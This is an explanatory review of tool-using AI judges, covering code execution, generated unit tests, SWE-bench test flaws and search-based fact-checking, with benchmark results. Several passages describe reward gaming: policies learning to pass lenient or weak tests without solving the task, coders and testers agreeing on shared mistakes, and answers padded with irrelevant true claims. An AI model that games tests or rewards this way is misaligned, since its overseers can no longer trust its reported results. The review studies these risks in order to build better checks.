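The test consists of 116 school word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Each pair contains the dataset's solution and GPT-4o's wrong one, so the judge may be inclined to repeat its own mistake. Some of the mistakes are also not calculation errors. In one problem, Carlos spends $90 planting a lemon tree, makes $7.50 a year from it, and wants to know how many years will pass before he starts earning money. A code interpreter would confirm the arithmetic in both solutions, which correctly divide 90 by 7.5 to get 12. GPT-4o stops there, but the dataset's solution adds a year because Carlos only breaks even in year 12.

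Two of the 116 labels were wrong, which is too few to explain the result.

On RewardMATH, by contrast, tools added 17 points to the simple judge's score and almost five to Arena-Hard's. Its problems are supposed to be hard for judges, but nobody selected them because GPT-4o failed on them. These results come from a single run of the system with tools, whereas the others average five runs. The two tests suggest that code execution helps a judge when the error is in the calculation, and that a set made entirely of one model's failures is a poor place to look for such errors.

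### When tools make a judge worse

A tool can overturn a correct verdict as well as a mistaken one. If a is the ordinary judge's accuracy, f the share of its wrong verdicts that the tools correct, and b the share of its right verdicts that they overturn:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

If the tools correct half of a judge's wrong verdicts, a judge with 70% accuracy improves as long as they overturn fewer than 21% of its right verdicts, but a judge with 97% accuracy improves only if they overturn fewer than 1.5%.

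This probably explains why tools lowered agreement by up to nine points on RewardBench's simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97% without them. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from the code interpreter caused the drop. Tools caused no similar drop on short factual questions or on RewardBench's math problems, where simple judges improved and the Arena-Hard judge stayed about the same.

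The fallback is meant to limit this kind of damage. On 1,554 RewardBench pairs about general chat and safety, which none of the tools was meant to help with, the system used the fallback 73.9% of the time and lost at most about two points. Because the fallback leaves the ordinary judge's verdict unchanged, the whole loss must come from the other 26% of pairs, where it could be nearly eight points. A developer whose data is mostly ordinary chat would gain little from this system and pay for many extra model calls.

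### Choosing a tool and using its result

To find out why tools failed, the researchers read 30 of these chat and safety pairs on which the system had used a tool and still picked the wrong answer in at least one run. In nine, it had chosen an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one when it should have picked the refusal. In 18, the ordinary judge was wrong too, so the tool had failed to correct an existing error. Six pairs fall in both groups and nine in neither.

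Better tool choice would therefore have fixed very little. The system chose badly in nine cases, and using the fallback in all of them would have corrected only three verdicts. More often, the judge got a result that didn't address what made one answer better. However, these pairs come from tasks the tools weren't meant for, so we can learn little from them about why the remaining 28% or so of programming verdicts were wrong.

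GPT-4o did need help choosing. When Findeis and colleagues gave it a code interpreter and web search with the ordinary prompts, but not the three-step system, agreement didn't improve notably on any of four datasets. With the Arena-Hard prompt, many of its replies also no longer ended in a verdict that software could extract. Xu and colleagues likewise found that untrained Qwen3 judges gained nothing from a code interpreter.

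### Agents as judges

Newer models have had much more practice with tools, so they may not need such a rigid procedure. Researchers use the term "agent-as-a-judge" for a judge that plans and carries out its own checks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of ways these judges choose tools. The most rigid follow fixed rules set in advance, much like the system above. More flexible judges search only when their evidence looks thin, or use each result to choose the next check. The most flexible run new tests of their own on the software they are judging.

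The 2026 studies of stronger judges use different tasks from those Findeis and colleagues used, so they aren't direct replications. In most of them, the judge evaluates other agents' work, such as editing a spreadsheet or reorganising files.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 records of agents working on web research, files and databases, and office software. Each judge decided whether the agent had succeeded, either from the record alone or with tools that let it browse the web or inspect a live copy of the files, database or desktop as the agent had left them. Tools raised the average F1 score, which here measures how well a judge identifies successes, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither model had any special training as a judge. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1.

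These gains are larger than most of those on factual answers, but much of the benefit must come from access to the live copy. If the record never shows a file's contents, a judge that sees only the record can't tell whether they are right. The scores without tools were also very low, with both models at an F1 of about 60. A judge that accepted everything would score 62, because the study's error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file tasks were successes.

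Tools cut DeepSeek-V3.2's false negatives on the file tasks from 30% to 9%, but it still accepted 49% of the failures, almost the same share as before. On the deeper web research tasks, its false positives rose from 21% to 36%. Training on these verdicts could cause trouble, because the policy would be rewarded for more of its successes but also for many of its failures. GPT-5 mini instead became stricter on several tasks, and its false positives on spreadsheets fell from 37% to 9%.

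Shi and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that tools consistently help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on the file tasks, and GPT-5 mini fell from 60.8 to 51.1 on broad web searches when it ran in a different agent framework, ReAct. More reasoning didn't always help either. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

The study also sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's errors by cause. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 3% of errors or less in every category, and failing to call a needed tool accounted for up to 22%. Most errors came after the judge had the evidence. It misread a tool's output in 40% to 67% of its errors, and reasoned badly from correct evidence in another 11% to 54%. The shares for office software are based on only a handful of errors. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder.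 The judge compared the files and found that one copy from each pair was still in the old folder. It accepted this as a defensible reading of the instruction, although the official check required both copies to move.

Tool results are much easier to use when they are enough to answer the question. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026), judges checked whether designs met requirements that their tools could measure directly. Over 1,900 verdicts each, the judges largely agreed with fixed programs that ran the same checks.

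### Tools for reading a long record

In the AJ-Bench experiments, tools gave the judge new information. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools help when the judge already has all the information. Its benchmark consists of recordings, typically about 120 steps long, of people doing computer tasks. To create failures, the researchers paired a recording with the instruction for a very similar task, such as one that calls for a triangle in a logo where the person drew a pentagon.

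One version of each judge received the whole recording in a single prompt, and the other was a coding agent that could open screenshots and search the action log. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures) for the 528 hardest items. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

| Judge | Whole recording at once | With tools |
|---|---|---|
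| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% |

With tools, GPT-5.5 gained 12 points and became better at recognising both successes and failures. Qwen 3.6 27B lost seven points. It caught slightly more failures (65%, up from 62%) but accepted only 75% of the successes, down from 94%. Tools can help a strong model that wasn't trained to judge, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's result shows that they don't always.

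Lù and colleagues warn that the two versions differ in other ways besides tool access, including how they select screenshots and manage long contexts. Switching the software around the model between two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, also changed GPT-5.5's score by 3.7 points and Qwen 3.6 27B's by 1.2. These changes are too small to account for GPT-5.5's gain or Qwen's loss.

On more conventional human-preference benchmarks, You et al. also report uneven gains across five agentic judges. We would expect this if tools mainly help with answers that contain something to check.

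## How do judges write and run tests before scoring code?

Findeis and colleagues' code checker examined each program separately, so it could run different tests on two programs for the same problem. A more systematic method is to write one set of tests and run every program on all of them.

1. A policy writes n solutions to a problem.
2. A language model reads the problem and writes m unit tests, each with an input and an expected output.
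3. An interpreter runs every solution on every test and records a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. The results form a matrix B with one row per solution and one column per test.
4. Each solution's score is the sum of its row, which is the number of tests it passed:

score of solution i = Bᵢ₁ + Bᵢ₂ + … + Bᵢₘ

A developer can use these scores for best-of-N selection or as training rewards. Running a program in the interpreter reliably shows what it outputs, but a language model generates the expected outputs, so the tests can be wrong.

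### How wrong tests affect the result

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Solution A is correct. Solution B treats "below" as "at or below", so it wrongly returns True for the list [5] and a threshold of 5. Two models each write four tests.

| Test writer | List | Threshold | Expected output | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
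| First model | 1, 4 | 5 | True | 1 | 1 |
| First model | 2, 9 | 5 | False | 1 | 1 |
| First model | 5 | 5 | False | 1 | 0 |
| First model | 3, 8 | 5 | True (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| Second model | 1, 4 | 5 | True | 1 | 1 |
| Second model | 5 | 5 | False | 1 | 0 |
| Second model | 2, 5 | 5 | True (wrong) | 0 | 1 |
| Second model | 7 | 7 | True (wrong) | 0 | 1 |

With the first model's tests, A wins 3 to 2. Both solutions fail the wrong test because its error is random and unrelated to B's mistake. With the second model's tests, B wins 3 to 2 because two of the tests contain the same misunderstanding as B.

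Writing more tests in the same proportions would only widen these leads. After 100 tests, A would win by 75 to 50 with the first model and lose by 50 to 75 with the second. More tests therefore help only while their errors differ from those in the solutions. Shared errors are a risk because one model often writes both the solutions and the tests, and an ambiguous problem can mislead two models in the same way.

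### CodeT

The method goes back to *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which had the same model write the solutions and the tests. The threshold problem comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that the paper used. The model code-cushman-001 wrote 61 correct solutions, which all passed the same 218 tests. Another 30 solutions mishandled the boundary but passed 226 tests, so choosing the solution that passed the most tests would have selected a wrong one.

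CodeT avoids this by also counting how many solutions agree. It groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group:

group score = number of solutions × number of tests they pass

The correct group scores 61 × 218 = 13,298 and the incorrect one 30 × 226 = 6,780, so CodeT picks a correct solution.

This works if wrong solutions rarely agree with each other, but fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Another HumanEval problem gives the formula "sum( first index value, last index value)", which means adding the first and last numbers in a list. The solutions in the top-scoring group added up the whole list instead. Chen and colleagues found 53 problems for which code-cushman-001 had written a correct solution but CodeT ranked a different group first. They blamed 20% of these failures on causes such as ambiguous wording and missed corner cases, and the rest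 on the model misunderstanding the problem.

Still, CodeT did much better than choosing at random. With code-davinci-002, the strongest model in the study, it raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. Ten tests per problem were enough for about half of that gain. On the hardest problems in APPS, accuracy rose only from 1.8% to 2.2%.

Weaker models also did better when code-davinci-002 wrote their tests. CodeGen, an open model, scored 36.7% with its own tests and 47.7% with those tests. Code-davinci-002's tests were better and also came from a different model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from avoiding shared mistakes.

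### How much do extra tests help?

*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this using plain row sums. For each problem in HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with more official tests, a policy wrote 200 solutions and a second model wrote 100 tests.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of tests. With GPT-4o writing the tests, the gain was 11% for solutions from Llama 3 8B and 5% for those from Llama 3 70B. Having more tests also made up for some lack of quality. Gemma 2 27B's tests were much less useful than Llama 3.1 70B's when each model wrote one test, but about as useful when each wrote 100.

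Extra tests helped most on problems that the policy rarely solved. When nearly every solution is correct, even poor tests usually lead to a correct choice. Adding more solutions helped less reliably. In one combination of models, accuracy fell as the number of solutions grew, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong program that happens to pass the tests.

### A small model trained to write tests

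Ma and colleagues also trained a small test writer called CodeRM-8B. They started with programming problems that came with correct solutions and had Llama 3.1 70B write tests for them. If a correct solution failed a test, Llama used the interpreter's error message to repair the test. The researchers then generated incorrect solutions with a weaker model and discarded tests that didn't reject them. They trained CodeRM-8B on the remaining tests.

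On MBPP Plus, another set of short Python problems, training raised accuracy from 63.3% to 65.0% without the second filter and to 66.3% with it.

The table shows how often each method chose a correct solution from 100 candidates on HumanEval Plus. ArmoRM, the scalar reward model from the earlier experiment on references, scores the code without running anything.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
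|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.6% | 73.7% | 67.8% | 83.0% |
| ArmoRM | 62.2% | 75.0% | 70.1% | 83.5% |
| CodeT, tests from Llama 3.1 70B | 65.3% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 85.3% |
| Row sums, tests from Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| Row sums, tests from CodeRM-8B | 72.0% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 86.4% |

CodeRM-8B's tests were about as useful as those from a model almost nine times its size. The gains were much smaller on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, where CodeRM-8B added 1.2 to 4.4 points. This is consistent with the finding that tests help more on hard problems, because the comparison behind that finding left out problems for which the policy had written no correct solution, and tests can't help on those.

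The error rates suggest that many of the tests made the same mistakes. A single test from CodeRM-8B rejected 38.6% of correct solutions and accepted 11.2% of wrong ones. A vote among 100 tests lowered false rejections only to 22.7% and raised false acceptances to 16.5%. If the errors were independent, the vote should have removed nearly all of them. The same pattern appeared with tests from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The exact voting rule affects these rates, but some wrong solutions evidently passed most of the tests.

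### Giving hard problems more tests

Since extra tests are most useful on hard problems, Ma and colleagues tried to spend their budget there. They trained a small classifier to predict λ, the share of the policy's solutions to a problem that would be correct. They then valued a budget of b on that problem as:

q = 1 − (1 − λ)ᵇ

This is the probability of at least one success in b attempts. A simple algorithm gives each unit of the budget to the problem where it raises q the most. For a problem with λ = 50%, the first three units add 50, 25 and 12.5 percentage points. For one with λ = 10%, they add 10, 9 and 8.1. The easier problem therefore gets the first three units, and the harder one gets the next few.

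The gain over an equal split was only about 0.5 points on MBPP Plus. One likely reason is that the formula describes repeated attempts to solve a problem, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit tests. A tenth test doesn't have a fixed chance of succeeding independently of the first nine.

### Tests that copy the program's mistakes

CodeRM-8B writes tests from both the problem and a candidate solution. The solution could help it use the right function name and input format, but could also lead it to copy the solution's mistakes into the tests.

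Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied systems where a language model writes code and then tests for it. Tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives an example in which a model wrote a test that required the faulty result when it was shown a faulty function, and the correct result when it was shown the correct version.

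CodeRM-8B may be especially prone to this because its training examples paired each test with a correct program. A developer can avoid the problem by showing the test writer only the task, though an ambiguous task could still mislead both models.

### CURE trains the coder and the test writer together

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce CURE, a method that trains one model both to solve problems and to write tests from the problem alone. They point out that writing a good test can be much easier than solving the problem, because the model can choose a small input and work out the answer by hand.

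They wanted tests that give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. They call the probability of this "reward precision", and it depends on three quantities:

- pᵤ is the share of generated tests that are correct.
- p₀₁ is the probability that a wrong solution passes a correct test.
- p₀₀ is the probability that a wrong solution passes a wrong test.

Take a correct solution A and a wrong solution B. If a test is correct, A passes it, and A gains a point on B whenever B fails, which has probability 1 − p₀₁. If a test is wrong, A fails it, and B gains a point on A with probability p₀₀. A's average gain per test is therefore:

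μ = pᵤ(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀

In the threshold example, three of the first model's four tests are correct. B passes two of the correct tests and fails the incorrect one, so μ = ¾ × ⅓ − ¼ × 0 = 0.25. For the second model, μ = ½ × ½ − ½ × 1 = −0.25.

Wang and colleagues prove that if μ is positive, reward precision approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. If μ is negative, it approaches zero. For a positive μ and m tests, they also give a minimum:

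reward precision ≥ 1 − e^(−μ²m/8)

This minimum is very cautious. With μ = 0.25 and 16 tests, it guarantees only 12%. If the first model kept writing tests in the same proportions, A would beat B about 99% of the time, because B would tie only if none of the 16 tests exposed its mistake.

The formula also explains why inaccurate tests can be useful. After training with CURE's reward, p₀₁ was 36.5% and p₀₀ was 9.1%. At those rates, μ is positive when more than about one test in eight is correct. A wrong test usually expects an output that no program produces, so it rarely favours a wrong solution.

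However, those rates are averages. On a problem that the model consistently misunderstands, p₀₀ can be close to 100%, and extra tests then make the wrong choice more likely. The proof assumes that the tests are sampled independently, but independent sampling doesn't remove a misunderstanding that affects every test.

### How CURE rewards a test

For each training problem, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests. The dataset's own tests, called ground-truth tests, then show which solutions are correct. Each solution's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. For a generated test, Wang and colleagues derive a reward from μ:

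- If every correct solution passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong solutions that fail it.
- If any correct solution fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong solutions that pass it.

Suppose six of the 16 solutions are correct. A test that all six pass and seven wrong solutions fail gets a reward of 7. A test that a correct solution fails and four wrong solutions pass gets −4. A trivial test that every solution passes gets 0, so the reward favors tests that separate correct programs from wrong ones. A simpler reward, which gave 1 for any test that all the correct solutions passed, led to worse error rates (42.2% for p₀₁ and 14.7% for p₀₀).

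The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B before and after training. Best-of-16 selection uses row sums from the model's own 16 tests.

| Benchmark | Correct tests | Correct single solutions | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8% → 73.3% | 36.4% → 47.5% | 51.7% → 60.2% |
| MBPP | 72.8% → 91.6% | 76.3% → 78.5% | 83.2% → 88.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% → 81.4% | 33.5% → 40.5% | 45.1% → 50.5% |
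| CodeContests | 43.8% → 86.0% | 25.6% → 32.1% | 33.4% → 44.4% |
| Codeforces | 20.7% → 82.3% | 7.3% → 12.1% | 12.5% → 25.9% |

Only about a fifth of the model's tests for Codeforces problems were correct before training, but using them to select solutions still raised accuracy from 7.3% to 12.5%. Training then improved the tests far more than the final results. The difference is even larger for Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model that was already good at coding. Its test accuracy rose by an average of 26 points across the five benchmarks, but its best-of-16 accuracy rose by less than two points.

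Better tests seem to help in their own right. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write solutions and compared the model's own tests with those from the trained 4-billion-parameter model. Best-of-16 accuracy averaged 48.3% with GPT-4o mini's tests and 53.8% with the smaller model's. The difference was only 1.8 points for the stronger GPT-4.1 mini.

They also used the small model's tests as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-14B. After 150 steps, the policy had improved about as much as one trained with ground-truth tests. This is promising for developers without ground-truth tests, but 150 steps is a short run, and a longer one would give the policy more chance to exploit weak tests.

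### Training without ground-truth tests

CURE needs ground-truth tests to sort correct solutions from wrong ones, though it needs no correct programs. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, 2026) removes this requirement by training a coder and a tester using only the results of running their code and tests against each other. This improved code generation by up to 14.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and by 21.6% in a more elaborate version that performed nearly as well as training with ground truth.

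The coder and the tester could learn to agree on the same mistakes. Other recent methods try to limit this risk in different ways.

- *Code-A1* (2026) trains the code model and the test model as adversaries.
- *CoSPlay* (2026) improves solutions and tests together without any training. One of its steps tries to break up groups of solutions and tests that agree for the wrong reasons.
- *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reuses CodeT's agreement between solutions and tests to discard invalid tests.
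- *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a generator that writes tests for each candidate and then runs every candidate on the whole pool. A correct program checks the tests during training, though not afterwards.

The last of these also includes a mathematical analysis that assumes independent tests, so it has the same limitation as CURE's. Running many tests takes time, and some reward models, such as the one in *RM-RF* (2026), evaluate tests without running them.

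More tests don't always add information either, because they may all catch the same obvious error. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) points out that most wrong solutions contain trivial or repeated errors, and only a few contain faults that are hard to detect.

### Testing changes to whole repositories

Contest problems usually ask for one short program, but professional programmers more often change a small part of a large repository (a project's full collection of code). SWE-bench Verified tests this kind of work with 500 problems based on real reports of bugs and missing features. The policy reads a report and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and hidden tests check the result.

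*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to choose among 26 patches that its own 32-billion-parameter agent wrote for each problem. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems, and at least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of them.

The execution-based method used a second trained agent, which explored the repository and wrote a script of ten tests for the reported bug. The system first ran the repository's existing tests and kept only the patches that did best, to filter out fixes that broke something else. It then scored those patches by how many of the new tests they passed.

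In the execution-free method, a model read the patch and the agent's record of its work and, without running anything itself, predicted whether the patch was correct.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Execution-free | 42.8% |
| Execution-based | 43.7% |
| Both combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 patches | 64.4% |

The two methods did about equally well but had different weaknesses. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the best correct patch from the best incorrect one. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others failed even on the correct patch because of errors in the test code. For a small group of problems, up to 10% of tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones, like the second model's two wrong tests in the threshold example.

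The execution-free model gave each patch a score between 0 and 1, so it could always separate two patches. But Jain and colleagues found that it relied partly on the agent's own comments, such as its claim that the fix worked. When they removed these comments, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 41.4%. When they removed the entire record of the agent's work, leaving only the patch, it fell to 37.6%. Most of the record's benefit seems to come from the agent's actions and their results, which may be good evidence, rather than from its comments.

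The combined method keeps the patches that the execution-free model ranks highest, then chooses the one that passes the most tests, using the model's score to break ties. With only the repository's existing tests, the method scored 47.4%, so the generated tests added 3.6 points. Tests from an earlier system that didn't explore the repository gave 48.8%.

More tests were also a better use of compute than more patches. With 16 patches, accuracy was 47.6%. Adding five more patches raised it to 48.4%, while running the test writer five more times instead raised it to 49.3%.

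These results use models from early 2025, and by February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. A stronger test writer would probably make fewer basic errors, but it might not find more tests that distinguish between patches, because stronger policies also make subtler mistakes.

### Human-written tests that reject correct code

Tests written by people have the same two kinds of error. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

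- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details of one particular solution. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned. A correct patch that used a different name failed immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had requested. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
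- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems the engineers examined, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. SWE-bench Verified was a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, and three experts had reviewed each problem, so these flaws are evidently easy to miss.

Such flaws matter much more for some uses than others. If a narrow test rejects every solution, it adds a zero to every row of the matrix and doesn't affect which solution wins. But SWE-bench counts a problem as solved only if the patch passes every test. A policy trained with that rule would get no reward on a problem with such a test, however good its patches were.

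OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers confirmed problems in 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers confirmed problems in 249 (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter passed, so the actual share could be higher. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

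The best models nonetheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have guessed the missing requirements or remembered them from its training data. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an unstated parameter from the software's release notes.

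### Human-written tests that accept wrong code

A model can also pass a broken task if the tests check too little. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, human engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents gave it for only 4.1%. The earlier audit could hardly have measured this problem, because OpenAI had examined only tasks that o3 often failed, and lenient tests make a task easier to pass.

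*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) checked code changes that language models had written for open-source projects for errors. The researchers ran each project's existing tests, then inspected 212 changes by hand. They found that a change could pass most or all of the tests and still be wrong.

Lenient tests are especially harmful in training because they reward the policy for incomplete work, and it may learn to pass the tests without solving the task. The damage is also harder to notice than with overly strict tests, because developers may investigate when good code unexpectedly fails but rarely investigate when code passes.

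Generated tests can fill some of these gaps. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) had models write post-conditions, which are formal statements of what must be true after a program runs. Of Claude 3.7's post-conditions that passed all the human-written tests, 32 (9.6%) failed automatically generated tests.

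## How do judges check factual claims by searching?

To check a factual claim, a judge searches for a page about it and decides whether the page supports the claim. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so most systems check them one at a time and combine the verdicts into a score.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model writes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions the film *The Devil's Advocate* and names the film's director. The standard procedure for checking such claims by searching has five steps.

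1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact. One of them is "Taylor Hackford directed the film".
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. Here it replaces "the film" with "*The Devil's Advocate*", since a search engine couldn't tell which film the claim means.
3. The software searches the web or an encyclopedia. It often collects only the title and a few lines of each page.
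4. A model reads the results and labels the claim supported or unsupported. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a claim is supported only if the evidence backs every part of it. For "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California", that means the founder, the year and the place.
5. A formula turns the labels into a score.

FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) established this approach for biographies. It skips the second step and checks every claim against a single Wikipedia page. In an example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Flaherty's page doesn't name the film's director, so FActScore marks the true claim about Hackford as unsupported.

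SAFE, from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024), added the rewriting step. It searches Google up to five times per claim instead of using a single page, and tries to discard irrelevant claims before searching.

### Why precision alone rewards saying little

The simplest score is factual precision. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them:

P = S / T

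A model can get a perfect score by stating one obvious fact and stopping. SAFE's score, called F1 at K, therefore also includes a form of recall. K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain:

R = min(1, S / K)

F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The table compares three invented answers with K set to 20.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 at 20 |
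|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Detailed biography | 25 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Longer, careless biography | 60 | 30 | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

Precision ranks the single sentence first, while F1 ranks it last. Precision also favours shorter answers in practice. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, its precision was 94.5% at about 100 words and 90.5% at 500. Their experiments suggest that precision drops mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably.

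F1 also has a weakness. It depends on the choice of K, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims in the answers from all the models they compare. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues found that changing which models were compared could move F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. This makes F1 scores from different papers hard to compare.

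### SAFE and its successors

Zhao and colleagues tested SAFE on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access labelled each claim, and the majority decided.

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

SAFE was much more accurate than FActScore but also much slower. It was still cheap compared with human fact-checkers, who cost about $4 per answer according to an estimate cited in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, first checks claims against a Wikipedia page, then runs one Google search for each claim the page doesn't support. SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates. BAFE's lead might be smaller on other topics, because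 biographies suit a method that starts with Wikipedia.

Song and colleagues found problems in how SAFE splits answers into claims. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place", from a description of Longwood House as one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Such trivial claims raise precision without making an answer more accurate. SAFE also extracted claims that no search could settle, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV".

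VeriScore extracts only claims that a reliable source could confirm. It reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. *VeriFastScore* (2025) then sped up the process with a single trained model that extracts and checks the claims together.

The newest of these systems, *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives the model more control. It trains a small model to group claims about the same person or event. If the model is confident about the whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it searches for evidence on the group's claims and writes a short note on the results, which it can reuse for later claims.

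The next table shows Zheng and colleagues' results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The FIRE method keeps searching until it can decide whether a claim is supported. The search counts are averages over this benchmark and another.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
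| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

SAFE accepted almost two-thirds of the unsupported claims. This doesn't necessarily contradict its 84.5% agreement with people in the earlier test, because a judge that accepts many unsupported claims can still have high accuracy when most claims are true.

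More surprisingly, GPT-4.1 without search had a higher macro-F1 than FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE, all of which used GPT-4.1 in this test. Searching may not be the reason, because the researchers scored a verdict only if the claim closely matched one on the human list. These four methods often split answers into claims differently from people, so each was scored on a somewhat different set of claims. Still, the result gives developers little reason to choose one of the older pipelines over a strong recent model alone, at least on topics the model knows well.

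### Using search results as a training reward

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow when a policy writes thousands of answers during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut this to less than five seconds. They then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this reward:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μw

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights on detail and relevance are λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

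The third term is there because a policy can make many true claims without answering the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law.

The researchers tried several versions of the reward. GPT-4o chose between each trained model's answers and those of the original model, and the table shows averages over six benchmarks.

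| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
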